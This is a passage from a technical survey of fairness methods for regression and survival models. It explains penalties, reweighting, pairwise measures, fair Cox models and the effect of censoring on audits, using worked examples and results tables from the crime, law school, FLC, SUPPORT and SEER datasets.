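- *Individual penalty*: the average of d × (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)² over all pairs.
- *Group penalty*: the square of the average of d × (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ) over all pairs.

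In two pairs with equal outcomes, the member of the first group might have a prediction 10 points higher than the member of the second group in one pair and 10 points lower in the other. The group penalty would then be zero because the differences cancel out, while the individual penalty would be 100.

Neither penalty measures separation exactly. Like other comparisons of averages, the group penalty misses differences in spread. The individual penalty rises with any error that pushes similar people's predictions apart, even if the error is unrelated to group membership. Both penalties are zero if everyone gets the same prediction, so a large enough weight on either one makes the model useless. Their advantage is that the combined problem is *convex*, so it has no misleading local solutions and standard software can solve it reliably.

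Berk and colleagues define the *price of fairness* as the error of the best model that reduces the penalty to a chosen fraction of its original value, divided by the error of the unconstrained model. As they demanded more fairness, this ratio rose steadily on the crime data and the law data (where they predicted bar passage by gender), but only mildly for COMPAS defendants and prison sentences. They conclude that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. Training a separate model for each group barely improved this trade-off in most cases.

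Their estimates for the crime data use only 454 random pairs of communities, out of the roughly 400,000 possible pairs between groups of 227 and 1,767. They report that adding more pairs made little difference.

### Separation from two guesses about the group

Steinberg and colleagues measure separation directly, using the helper classifiers described at the start. Their method begins with the ratio

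r = P(ŷ | y, A = 1) / P(ŷ | y, A = 2),

which shows how much more common a prediction ŷ is in the first group than in the second among cases with the same outcome y. Separation holds if r is always 1. Both probabilities are densities that are hard to estimate, but Bayes' rule allows each to be rewritten:

P(ŷ | y, A = a) = P(A = a | y, ŷ) × P(ŷ | y) / P(A = a | y).

The density P(ŷ | y) is the same for both groups, so it disappears when one divides the first group's expression by the second's. This leaves

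r = [P(A = 1 | y, ŷ) / P(A = 2 | y, ŷ)] ÷ [P(A = 1 | y) / P(A = 2 | y)].

The two brackets are the odds of belonging to the first group, with and without knowledge of the prediction. A classifier can estimate each one. Suppose 20% of communities with a crime rate of 0.3 have a Black majority, so the odds are 0.25. Among the communities in this set for which the model predicted 0.5, the share is 50%, so the odds are 1. The ratio is 4, so the model makes this overestimate four times as often for communities with a Black majority as for others with the same recorded crime rate.

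Averaging r over all cases can hide unfairness. If r is 0.5 for half the cases and 1.5 for the rest, the average is 1, which would indicate perfect fairness. A single case can also dominate the average if a classifier gives one group a probability close to zero. The information measure, which runs from 0 to 1, avoids the cancellation by averaging the logarithm of the factor by which the prediction raises the estimated probability of each case's actual group.

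Steinberg and colleagues applied Berk's group penalty to the crime data. With little weight on the penalty, the model predicted more crime for majority-Black communities than for others with the same recorded rate. As they increased the weight, the average ratio reached its ideal value while the information measure still showed a violation. Separation improved largely because all the predictions moved towards the overall mean, so demographic parity improved too. However, accuracy fell, and sufficiency, which had almost held at first, no longer did.

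### Reweighting the training data

Measuring separation does not produce it. Xi and Yu try to do so by adapting a method for classification that reweights the training data before anyone fits a model. Each case gets the weight

W(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y).

When group and outcome are both categories, the weights can be calculated by counting. Suppose 20 of 100 communities have a Black majority, 30 have high crime, and 12 have both. If the two characteristics were unrelated, only 6 would have both, so each of the 12 gets a weight of 6/12, or 0.5. After reweighting, group and outcome are unrelated in the training data, so a model is less likely to use one to predict the other.

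For amounts, P(y) and P(a, y) are densities again. Xi and Yu estimate them either by counting neighbours within a fixed distance or by placing a small bell curve on each data point and adding the curves up. Both methods need a setting for what counts as near, which Xi and Yu chose by testing several values. Computing the weights therefore requires pooling similar cases, as computing the measure did earlier.

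They prove that the method guarantees separation on the training data if a case's other characteristics are independent of its group once the outcome is known. Under that assumption, communities with the same crime rate would have the same mix of incomes, jobs and housing whatever their racial composition, and any model that used only those characteristics would satisfy separation without reweighting. The proof therefore covers only the harm from using race directly, and the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

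Xi and Yu compared it with the three earlier approaches. They used linear regression and averaged the results over 20 random splits of the data. The groups were Black and white students for the law data, and communities with and without a white majority for the crime data. The separation measure is the information measure before rescaling, so 0 still means fair.

| Method | Law, squared error | Law, separation measure | Crime, squared error | Crime, separation measure |
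|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Berk and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| Narasimhan and colleagues | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| FairReweighing, neighbours | 0.074 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| FairReweighing, bell curves | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

On the crime data, reweighting left about half as large a violation of separation as the best rival at a similar error. The comparison favours reweighting because none of the other methods aims specifically at separation, as Xi and Yu acknowledge. Those methods still do surprisingly well. Agarwal's algorithm enforces demographic parity, yet it removed three quarters of the violation there. A shift in its predictions towards the mean would explain this, as it did in Steinberg's experiment.

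### Which of two communities has more crime?

Narasimhan and colleagues avoid densities altogether by asking only about order. Their measure extends the xAUC, which compares reoffenders with non-reoffenders across groups, to outcomes that are amounts:

A(a > b) = P(Ŷ > Ŷ′ | Y > Y′, first case from group a, second from group b).

*Pairwise equal opportunity* applies to pairs of one male and one female student with different grades. It requires the model to be equally likely to rank a pair correctly whether the man or the woman has the higher grade.

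This is also a reduction to classification, because whether the first scores higher than the second is a yes-or-no question. Narasimhan and colleagues could therefore train their models with existing software for constrained classification, again as a game that ends in a random mixture of models. On the law data, the gap between the two chances fell from 0.30 to 0.02, while the squared error rose only from 0.142 to 0.143. The constrained model still ranked only about two thirds of the pairs correctly.

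The experiment on the crime data compared pairs of communities instead of dividing the communities into groups. In some pairs, the community with more crime also had the larger share of Black residents, and in others it had the smaller share. The gap between these two kinds of pairs fell from 0.33 to 0.03, but the squared error rose by a third, from 0.021 to 0.028.

They also ran a version that counted a community as "high crime" if it was above the 70th percentile. The ordinary model's gap was then only 0.18. The two models had different training objectives, so the cutoff may not explain the whole difference. But it does exclude every pair of communities on the same side of the line, including many close pairs that are hard to rank. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no version would have found a much smaller disparity.

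Like the concordance index, this measure does not reflect the size of the predictions. Equal accuracy across groups also does not guarantee separation. If two groups have the same outcomes and their errors are symmetric around zero but more spread out in one group, the two chances are equal even though predictions are less reliable for that group. *Comparative Separation* finds that its own pairwise criterion is equivalent to separation, but that result is for binary classification.

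### When the protected attribute is also an amount

Age, income and a community's racial composition are continuous quantities. Dividing them into groups at a cutoff, such as 50% Black residents, loses information, just as applying a threshold to outcomes does. Comparing communities in pairs, as in Narasimhan's crime experiment, avoids the cutoff. However, it only takes into account which community has the larger share of Black residents and ignores how much the shares differ.

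Steinberg's classifiers cannot estimate an amount, so Xi and Yu replace them with two linear regressions. One estimates the share of Black residents from the true crime rate, and the other from both the true rate and the prediction. If s₁ and s₂ are the typical errors of these estimates, the measure equals ln(s₁/s₂). It was 0.205 for ordinary regression on the crime data, which means that adding the prediction reduced the error by almost a fifth. After reweighting, the measure was 0.011, and adding the prediction reduced the error by about 1%.

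The first regression in the printed formula uses the prediction as its input instead of the true rate, which would test sufficiency rather than separation. The error may be only in the text, since the measure rises and falls with the separation measure for two groups. A more serious limitation is that a straight line can miss differences in spread, which were Steinberg's reason for not comparing averages.

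Reweighting can handle several such attributes at once. When Xi and Yu protected the shares of Black, white and Asian residents together, the version with bell curves reduced the measure from 0.201 to 0.022 for the Black share and from 0.274 to 0.022 for the white share. It stayed at 0.002 for the Asian share, which had almost no violation to begin with. The model explained 49% of the variation, down from 64%.

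Each added protected attribute spreads the same 1,994 communities over more combinations of values, so fewer are similar enough to pool. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) treats ten percentages in the crime data as protected attributes, covering race, age, foreign birth and limited English. A competing method in that study first compresses the ten into two combined measures that keep only 64% of their variation.

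## Hospital survival data: adding fairness terms to survival models

Hospitals and health agencies use survival models to decide who needs care soonest. The methods that made predicted grades and crime rates fairer cannot be applied directly to these models, because they need a known outcome for everyone and usually a loss that can be calculated one person at a time. Since 2020, researchers have adapted them to censored data, mostly using the same few public datasets. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Chen, 2024) uses three of these datasets.

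| Dataset | People | Event | Share censored | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC | 7,874 residents of a US county aged 50 or over | death | 72.5% | age, sex |
| SUPPORT | 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients | death | 31.9% | age, race, sex |
| SEER | 28,018 breast cancer patients in US registries | death | 65.4% | age, race |

The FLC data come from a study of whether blood proteins called free light chains predict mortality. In all three datasets, the two age groups are people over 65 and everyone else.

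As with the law school data, papers can use different data under the same name. Hu and Chen describe patients in SUPPORT by 14 characteristics, and an ordinary Cox model orders about 60% of comparable pairs correctly. *Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization* (Do, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses 66 characteristics and reaches 84%.

### How the Cox loss links patients

Write exp f(x) for a person's multiplier, the number by which the Cox model multiplies the baseline hazard. Newer versions calculate f(x) with a neural network instead of a weighted sum. Let Yᵢ be the time at which observation of person i ends, and let Δᵢ be 1 if it ends with the event and 0 if it ends with censoring. Training minimises the average of

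ℓᵢ = −Δᵢ [f(xᵢ) − ln Σⱼ exp f(xⱼ)],

where the sum covers everyone still under observation at time Yᵢ, including person i. The loss is therefore minus the logarithm of a probability. Given that one of these people has the event at that moment, it is the probability, according to the model, that it happens to person i.

In the clinic example from the start, suppose the multipliers exp f(x) are 6 for Ada, 8 for Ben, 2 for Carla, 3 for Dev and 1 for Eva.

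| Relapse | Patients still under observation | Sum of their multipliers | Probability for this patient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, month 2 | all five | 20 | 30% | 1.20 |
| Carla, month 6 | Carla, Dev, Eva | 6 | 33% | 1.10 |
| Dev, month 9 | Dev, Eva | 4 | 75% | 0.29 |

Ben and Eva have no loss of their own because they are censored, but their multipliers affect other patients' losses. If the model raised Ben's multiplier from 8 to 18, Ada's loss would rise from 1.20 to 1.61, even though her prediction had not changed.

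The loss in one group depends on the predictions for the other groups. This is a problem for methods that limit the average loss in each group, such as the ceiling that Agarwal and colleagues proposed for regression, but a penalty can still be added to the total loss.

### Penalties on predicted risk

The earliest fair Cox models were motivated by a shortage of places in home care. Some state programmes within Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, help older and disabled people live outside nursing homes. Places traditionally went to whoever had waited longest, but in October 2019 Maryland began ranking its waiting list by the predicted time until a person would enter a nursing home. In *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models*, Keya, Islam and colleagues (2020) tried to make such rankings fair. The waiting-list data are not public, so they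 tested their models on the FLC and COMPAS data.

Write H(x) for the multiplier exp f(x). Keya and colleagues propose three penalties:

- *Individual*: the sum over all pairs of max(0, |H(xᵢ) − H(xⱼ)| − D(xᵢ, xⱼ)), where D is the distance between the two people's characteristics. A pair adds to the penalty only if their predicted risks differ by more than their characteristics do.
- *Group*: the largest difference between any group's average H and the average for everyone.
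- *Intersectional*: the largest difference between the logarithms of the average H in any two subgroups, such as women over 65 and men of 65 or under.

Training then minimises the usual loss plus λ times one penalty. Keya and colleagues chose the λ that gave the fairest model without lowering the concordance index by more than 5%. The subgroups in the table combine race and sex for COMPAS, and age and sex for FLC. The ratio compares the subgroups with the highest and lowest average predicted hazard.

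| Model | COMPAS, concordance | COMPAS, ratio | FLC, concordance | FLC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cox | 0.665 | 3.0 | 0.803 | 17.0 |
| Individual penalty | 0.634 | 2.1 | 0.790 | 1.5 |
| Group penalty | 0.658 | 1.3 | 0.777 | 2.1 |
| Intersectional penalty | 0.645 | 1.1 | 0.789 | 1.9 |

On FLC, the ordinary model predicted an average hazard 17 times higher for the highest-risk subgroup than for the lowest-risk subgroup. The penalties reduced this ratio to about 2 or less and lowered concordance by less than three percentage points.

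The small loss in concordance offers limited reassurance because concordance depends only on the order of the risks. A model can reduce all three penalties by pulling everyone's risk towards the same value, and a selection rule based on concordance will not rule out such a model. Something like this seems to have happened on FLC, where the individual penalty lowered the average log-likelihood, which does depend on the size of the risks, from −6.37 to −6.92.

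Keya and colleagues found that some fair models had a lower *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. They suggest that the penalties reduce overfitting, the learning of accidental patterns in the training data. But overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the ordinary FLC model ordered new patients slightly better than those it was trained on (0.803 against 0.794).

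### Bringing in what happened to the patients

None of these penalties uses true outcomes. Hu and Chen (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis*, object that predicting equal risk for old and young patients often makes no sense in healthcare, because age is a strong predictor of many outcomes. They prefer predictions that are similarly accurate at all ages.

Rahman and Purushotham, also in 2022, rewrote Keya's individual and group penalties to take account of observed times and censoring. They applied them to models that use *pseudo-values*, which replace each patient's partly unknown outcome with a number. To find Ben's pseudo-value for the chance of getting past month 9 without a relapse, the clinic calculates the Kaplan–Meier estimate with him (4/15) and without him (1/4). With five patients in total, his pseudo-value is

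5 × 4/15 − 4 × 1/4 = 1/3.

This equals the estimated chance that a patient who is well in month 4 gets past month 9. Once every patient has a pseudo-value, the model can learn from these values much as in ordinary regression. But they are not always valid probabilities. For example, Eva's pseudo-value is 4/3, which is greater than 1.

Do and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the approach applies only to models trained on pseudo-values. This limitation does not extend to the penalties, which Hu and Chen later added to several other kinds of survival model.

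Another option is to build fairness into a decision tree, which repeatedly splits patients into groups with different survival. *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty* (2023) chooses each split by a criterion that combines accuracy with fairness and accounts for censoring. The method needs no measure of distance between patients and no tuning of settings such as λ. Do and colleagues point out that an earlier method of this type works only for trees and requires continuous attributes such as age to be divided into bands.

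### Predicted times that do not reveal the group

Do and colleagues aim for demographic parity in the predicted time itself. Keya's group penalty compares only average multipliers, which can be equal even when predicted survival differs. Suppose everyone in one group has a multiplier of 2, while another group is split evenly between 1 and 3. If the baseline hazard adds up to 0.5 over five years, predicted five-year survival is exp(−1), or 37%, in the first group. In the second, it is the average of exp(−0.5) and exp(−1.5), or 41%.

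Their penalty is the *mutual information* between the group A and the predicted time T:

I(A, T) = E[ln (p(A, T) / (p(A) p(T)))].

The fraction compares how often a group and a predicted time occur together to how often they would if they were unrelated. The result is zero only under full parity.

The formula usually has no closed form, so a second neural network estimates it. In each round, the program draws a time τᵢ for every patient from the survival model's predictions and pairs it with the patient's real group aᵢ. It also makes a second set of pairs in which it has shuffled the groups. The second network assigns each pair a number ψ and is trained to maximise

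average of ψ(aᵢ, τᵢ) − ln (average of exp ψ(a′ᵢ, τᵢ)),

where a′ᵢ is the shuffled group. The maximum is close to the mutual information if the network is flexible enough. The survival model is trained to fit the data while keeping this value low. As in Agarwal's algorithm, the two sides play a game. As with Steinberg's helper classifiers, a poor network can make the predictions look fairer than they are.

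This method works with any survival model whose likelihood can be differentiated. That helps with a problem noted in *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis* (2026), that established fairness measures rely on hazard ratios and so do not suit models that do not produce them.

Do and colleagues illustrate the need for such a method with models that did not use sex. The models overestimated women's risk of death on FLC and on data from Framingham, a long-running study of heart disease. In general, leaving out the protected attribute does not guarantee fairness. When Wang and colleagues changed their data so that sex correlated with other characteristics, the model without sex had the largest gap in how it ranked men and women against each other.

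Parity is compatible with accuracy only to the extent that the groups' true survival is similar. On FLC, the parity term corrected the women's predictions and brought the predicted curves for both sexes closer to the observed ones. This was possible because similar shares of women and men died during the study (27% and 28%). In Framingham, where 24% of women and 40% of men died, the term moved the predictions towards the middle of the two observed curves.

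Do and colleagues also tested the effect of following one group for less time. In the FLC training data, they cut the men's follow-up from 15 years to as little as 7 and treated later deaths as censored. The gap between the ordinary models' Brier scores for men and women grew, but the mutual information penalty still reduced it without raising the overall score much. A fixed cut-off is a mild test because it doesn't depend on a patient's health. Do and colleagues leave censoring that does depend on health, known as informative censoring, to later work.

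In hospitals, another event often makes the event of interest impossible. For example, a patient in a coma may die before waking up. Many analysts record such a death as censoring, as if the patient could still wake up later. *Competing Risks* (2025) found no earlier study of how this practice affects fairness. Hu and Chen explain how to extend their method to several competing events but do not test the extension.

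### Minimising the loss of the worst-served

All the group penalties require groups named in advance. Hu and Chen avoid this by minimising the worst average loss over every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of patients. This method, *distributionally robust optimization*, can protect groups that nobody thought to list, such as older women of one race with a particular illness, and it doesn't require dividing age into groups.

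Suppose one model has a loss of 1 for 90% of patients and 3 for the other 10%, while a second model has losses of 1.2 and 2 for the same groups. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average loss is lower, at 1.20 compared with 1.28. Hu and Chen's method with α set to 0.1 selects the second, because the loss for its worst-served tenth of patients is 2 instead of 3.

Nobody could check every possible subpopulation separately. The method therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst average loss:

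C × √(average of max(0, ℓᵢ − η)²) + η, where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1).

The computer alternates between finding the η that makes the expression smallest for the current model and adjusting the model with η fixed. Patients whose loss is below η have no influence in that round, so training concentrates on the patients with the highest losses.

The theory requires each patient's loss to depend only on that patient, but the Cox loss also depends on other patients. Hu and Chen try three solutions. The simplest, which has no theoretical justification, is to use the Cox loss anyway.

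*Sample splitting* divides the patients at random into two halves. The program compares each patient in the first half only with patients in the second half who are still under observation, and then swaps the halves. If Ada and Carla are in the first half and Ben, Dev and Eva in the second, Ada's loss is −ln(6/18), or 1.10, and no longer depends on Carla's multiplier. With the second half held fixed, the losses in the first half are independent of one another, so the theory applies. Hu and Chen prove that the gap between the quantity being minimised and its value for the whole population shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. They do not prove that any particular groups end up with similar accuracy.

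The *exact* solution works only for the Cox model. It estimates the baseline hazard h₀ during training instead of afterwards, as a rate that stays constant between one event and the next. The loss becomes

ℓᵢ = −Δᵢ [f(xᵢ) + ln h₀(Yᵢ)] + H₀(Yᵢ) exp f(xᵢ),

where H₀(Yᵢ) is the baseline hazard added up to time Yᵢ. Everyone shares the baseline, but no other patient's multiplier appears in the formula. In ordinary training, the two losses lead to the same f(x), a result that the statistician Norman Breslow published in 1972.

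The choice of loss also changes who counts as badly served. If the clinic's model gave all five patients the same multiplier, the usual loss would be ln 5 = 1.61 for Ada, ln 3 = 1.10 for Carla and ln 2 = 0.69 for Dev. Losses tend to be larger for people who have the event early, because more people are still under observation then. Censored patients always have a loss of zero. Nearly three quarters of the patients in FLC are censored, so the simple version treats them as perfectly predicted, even with sample splitting. Under the exact loss, censored patients can have losses above zero, and the loss is large for a patient who stays well for years despite a high predicted risk.

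### Accuracy and fairness in the experiments

Hu and Chen compared their three versions with the earlier penalties. The results below are for linear Cox models, averaged over ten runs. The gap is the difference in concordance between the groups, in percentage points. Each group's concordance is calculated by pairing its members with patients from all groups. The last column for each dataset is a Brier score averaged over time.

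| Model | SUPPORT by sex: concordance | Gap | Brier | SEER by race: concordance | Gap | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Cox | 60.3% | 1.4 | 0.230 | 70.3% | 2.5 | 0.213 |
| Keya's group penalty | 60.3% | 1.4 | 0.230 | 69.5% | 2.9 | 0.207 |
| Rahman and Purushotham's group penalty | 60.2% | 1.4 | 0.231 | 70.4% | 2.5 | 0.209 |
| Worst average loss, simple | 57.3% | 0.4 | 0.221 | 69.3% | 2.3 | 0.187 |
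| Worst average loss, split | 57.0% | 0.4 | 0.457 | 68.7% | 2.8 | 0.187 |
| Worst average loss, exact | 58.8% | 0.9 | 0.312 | 68.3% | 1.3 | 0.242 |

Hu and Chen conclude that their method often improves fairness without a significant drop in accuracy. The SUPPORT results support the claim about fairness, but some of the Brier scores are very poor. The split and exact versions scored worse than 0.25, which is the score for predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone at every time, though they still ordered patients better than chance.

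On the FLC dataset, the gap between age groups was only 0.5 percentage points. The simple version reduced it to 0.05 percentage points, a change too small for patients to notice.

The advantage was less consistent with neural networks. For DeepHit, which predicts the probability of the event in each period, the simple version reduced the gap between age groups on SUPPORT from 3.6 to 2.9 points. A penalty that explicitly used the age groups reduced it to 1.2 but lowered concordance slightly more. The simple version increased DeepHit's gap between men and women on SUPPORT from 0.6 to 1.2.

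Hu and Chen's models scored exactly zero on some of Rahman and Purushotham's fairness measures. These measures depend on a scale constant chosen in advance, and Hu and Chen acknowledge that the zeros disappear when they make the constant smaller. A zero may mean that the model predicts almost the same risk for everyone.

Do and colleagues compared their method with the earlier ones, including the simple version of Hu and Chen's 2022 method. All the models below are Cox models with neural networks. The groups are women and men in FLC and Framingham, and four racial and ethnic groups in SUPPORT. Each figure is the change from the ordinary model, and a decrease is an improvement.

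| Dataset | Method | Gap in predicted survival | Gap in Brier score | Overall Brier score | Overall calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC | Mutual information | −71% | −30% | +1% | +29% |
| FLC | Keya's group penalty | −51% | −15% | +14% | +148% |
| FLC | Hu and Chen | −51% | −15% | +14% | +150% |
| Framingham | Mutual information | −4% | −2% | 0% | −3% |
| Framingham | Keya's group penalty | −25% | +7% | +37% | +13% |
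| Framingham | Hu and Chen | −50% | +4% | +14% | +59% |
| SUPPORT | Mutual information | −23% | −2% | +1% | +1% |
| SUPPORT | Keya's group penalty | −29% | +7% | +39% | +22% |
| SUPPORT | Hu and Chen | −27% | +6% | +38% | +19% |

The mutual information penalty did best on FLC and changed little on Framingham, where the groups' true survival differs most. The other two methods brought predicted survival closer together on every dataset but made the predicted probabilities much worse. Do and colleagues tested Rahman and Purushotham's group penalty on a pseudo-value model. On FLC, the penalty halved the gap in predicted survival and changed the overall Brier score by less than 1%.

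Do and colleagues attribute the poor Brier scores to methods that equalise the multipliers and ignore the baseline hazard. The baseline should not affect parity, since everyone in a Cox model shares it, but it does affect whether the predicted probabilities are correct. The comparison also favours their method, because they selected every model's settings by Brier score, whereas Keya's selection rule uses concordance.

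The two teams found opposite effects. In Hu and Chen's experiments, the simple version improved the neural Cox model's Brier score on both FLC and SUPPORT. However, Hu and Chen adjust the score for censoring, while the formula that Do and colleagues print includes no such adjustment. A hospital that wanted to tell patients their chances of survival would have to check the predicted probabilities against its own records.

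### Similar predictions for similar patients

Group comparisons can hide unfair treatment of individuals. Keya's individual penalty addresses this with a distance between patients, but this distance is hard to choose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Fairness under Uncertainty*, give the example of severe COVID-19. A ten-year age difference changes the risk little for patients under 25 but a lot after 65, so no single way of converting years into risk suits all patients.

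For each patient, the method ranks the other patients twice, first by how similar their characteristics are to the patient's and then by how similar their predicted risk is. The predictions are fair to the patient if the two rankings agree. Comparing rankings avoids having to convert years into units of risk, but somebody still has to decide which patients are alike.

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare each prediction with those of the patient's neighbours. Let fᵢ be the prediction for patient i, and let Pᵢⱼ be a weight that is larger for more similar patients and zero beyond a set distance. The weights for each patient add up to 1. The *local residual* is

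rᵢ = fᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ fⱼ,

so a positive value means that the patient's prediction is higher than the average of similar patients' predictions. Training adds λ times the average of rᵢ² to the usual loss. For a model that predicts whole survival curves, the penalty uses the squared distance between the patient's curve and the neighbours' average curve, added up over time.

The residual shows which patients have unusual predictions, unlike a list of mismatched pairs, so a doctor could review those cases. But differences between neighbours can cancel out. A patient with a predicted survival of 50% has a residual of zero if their only two neighbours are equally similar to them and have predictions of 20% and 80%. A patient with no neighbours within the set distance also gets a residual of zero, so predictions for people with the rarest histories look perfectly fair. Zhao and Ng therefore recommend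 reporting how many patients have neighbours.

A patient's residual also depends on who else is in the data. If a model underestimates the risk of everyone with a certain condition by the same amount, their residuals can all be small, because the model makes the same error for similar patients.

Zhao and Ng tested the method on FLC and two much smaller datasets, one covering 481 heart patients and the other 432 people at risk of re-arrest. Stronger penalties made predictions for similar people more alike. The balance between fairness and accuracy varied from dataset to dataset, and the method did not consistently beat the older approach of penalising differences between pairs.

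### Equal risk, equal accuracy or a better result for the worst-served

The objection to equal predicted risk is strongest for age. In Maryland's waiting list, older applicants are presumably more likely to need a nursing home soon. If the model had to give applicants over and under 65 the same average risk, some places would go to younger people who could have waited. The objection is weaker for race where the records reflect unequal access to care. Keya and colleagues leave the choice among their definitions to the people affected. Do and colleagues accept that some diseases affect groups differently for genetic reasons, and would like to extend their method to separation. They found this difficult because the true time to the event is unknown for censored patients.

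Equal accuracy allows predicted risk to differ with age, but it can be achieved by making predictions worse. In Hu and Chen's results on SUPPORT, both men and women appear to have lost accuracy as the gap between them narrowed. The ordinary model's concordance was 60.3%, with a gap of 1.4 points between the sexes. Under the simple version, concordance was 57.3% and the gap was 0.4 points. If overall concordance is roughly an average of the figures for the two sexes, the lower figure was at least 58.8% under the ordinary model, and the higher figure was at most 57.8% under the simple version. These bounds are approximate because the measures for groups and for the whole sample differ slightly.

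This is a surprising result for a method designed to help the worst-served. A likely reason is that Hu and Chen chose the value of α that gave the smallest gap between named groups, provided that concordance fell by no more than 5%. Suppose an ordinary model has a concordance of 63% in one group and 58% in another of the same size. One setting of α gives 61% and 59%, and another gives 57.5% in both. Their rule picks the second setting, which leaves both groups worse off than under the ordinary model. A rule that chose the best result for the worst-served group would pick the first. Hu and Chen used their rule because others in the field do, and they acknowledge that it brings group labels back into a method meant to work without them.

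Improving the worst-served group has limits too. The patients with the highest losses may be unpredictable, and a model that concentrates on them can learn noise. If one group's deaths are hard to predict from the available measurements, a small improvement for that group may require much worse predictions for everyone else. In Pfohl and colleagues' study of statins, methods of this type were among those that typically did no better than standard training for any group.

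When doctors use predictions to choose each patient's treatment, making the predictions less accurate for one group does not help another. On a waiting list, however, patients compete for places, and a group with poor predictions can end up with few of them, as in Cole's admissions example. Making predictions less accurate for the better-served group would move some places to the other group, but some of those places would go to people with less need. An agency could divide the places the same way by reserving some for each group, and still use the most accurate ranking within each group.

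## Stroke and heart disease: measuring fairness when some outcomes are not observed

Doctors use predicted ten-year risks of stroke and heart disease to decide who should take statins or get other preventive care. Few studies observe all their patients for ten years, because people move, change insurers or die of something else. If one group tends to leave the study sooner than another, an auditor can find unfairness where there is none or miss real unfairness.

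### Two groups with the same risk

Suppose a hospital follows two groups of 100 patients each for two years. In each group, 20 people have a stroke in the first year and 20 in the second. Everyone in Group A stays under observation, so the auditor sees all 40 strokes. In Group B, half of the 80 people who have not had a stroke leave after the first year. Of the 40 who stay, 10 have a stroke in the second year. The other 10 second-year strokes happen to people who have left.

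| How the auditor treats the 40 leavers | Calculation | Two-year stroke rate in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as free of stroke | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Drops them | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate | 1 − 0.80 × 0.75 | 40% |

As in the clinic example, the Kaplan–Meier estimate includes the people who left up to the time they left. This gives an 80% chance of avoiding a stroke in the first year and 75% in the second.

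A model that predicts a 40% risk for everyone is right about both groups. An auditor who counts the people who left as healthy would conclude that the model overestimates Group B's risk, and one who excludes them would conclude that the model underestimates it. Wang, Dzuong and colleagues (2024) write in *Individual Fairness with Group Awareness Under Uncertainty* that existing fairness research takes one of these two shortcuts.

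The shortcuts also appear in medical studies. In *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a ten-year event rate of 1.8% for 554,675 American patients. This is the share of patients with a recorded event (9,858), but average follow-up was only about seven years, so the true ten-year rate is probably nearer 2.5%. The calibration plots, however, use Kaplan–Meier estimates.

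The Kaplan–Meier estimate is correct here only because the leavers had strokes at the same rate as the people who stayed. If they left because their health was failing, and 20 of the 40 had a stroke in the second year, the true rate would be 50% but the estimate would still be 40%. Without any assumption about the leavers, the data show only that the rate is between 30% and 70%.

*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) describes such informative censoring as very common in real data and proposes a sensitivity analysis to address it. The analyst assumes a formula, called a copula, for how closely the time of leaving and the time of the event are linked, and uses it to calculate the survival function. The analyst cannot determine the strength of the link from the records, so a careful auditor would report results for several strengths.

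### Reducing survival to a yes-or-no question

An auditor can also pick a time horizon, ask who has had a stroke by then, and use the tools of classification. This is sound if the decision depends on that horizon and the auditor knows what happened to everyone up to it. Decisions about statins nearly meet the first condition, since the guidelines that Pfohl and colleagues studied base them on ten-year risk. The second condition usually fails. In Group B, for example, the auditor doesn't know whether 40 people had a stroke within two years.

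Sonabend and colleagues doubt that horizons match the moment of decision. They also object that evaluating models at fixed horizons usually makes people overconfident in them. The article they cite supports only the claim that the concordance index is the wrong measure for a fixed period, which is a reason to choose a different measure. The doubt about timing is the stronger objection, because if doctors act at different times for different patients, a model can look fair at three years and unfair at one.

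### Eight measures and deliberately added bias

Sonabend and colleagues then tested whether existing measures of accuracy for survival models can detect unfairness. They split each of 29 public datasets at random into two halves and left one half unchanged. In the other, they either shuffled the characteristics of between 0% and 90% of the patients, to imitate poor-quality data about a disadvantaged group, or deleted that share of patients, to imitate a group that researchers rarely recruit. They fitted a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, to each half and compared its accuracy on the two.

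The table gives the average gap between the halves. The four measures in the middle judge the whole predicted survival curve against what happened.

| Measure | Shuffled: 0% | Shuffled: 90% | Deleted: 0% | Deleted: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance index | 0.034 | 0.138 | 0.032 | 0.116 |
| Concordance index, weighted for censoring | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.040 | 0.116 |
| Brier score | 0.054 | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.117 |
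| Log loss over time | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
| Log-likelihood, weighted for censoring | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.086 |
| Log-likelihood for censored data | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.101 |
| Observed events divided by predicted events | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.270 |
| D-calibration | 2.68 | 3.01 | 2.85 | 3.81 |

The two concordance indices, the Brier score and the log loss all changed clearly both when patients were missing and when their data were poor. The ratio of observed to predicted events rose sharply in the first case but only slightly in the second. D-calibration, which tests whether the predicted survival curves have the right overall distribution, did not reliably detect either problem. Sonabend and colleagues conclude that concordance captures bias best, but warn that it does not measure calibration.

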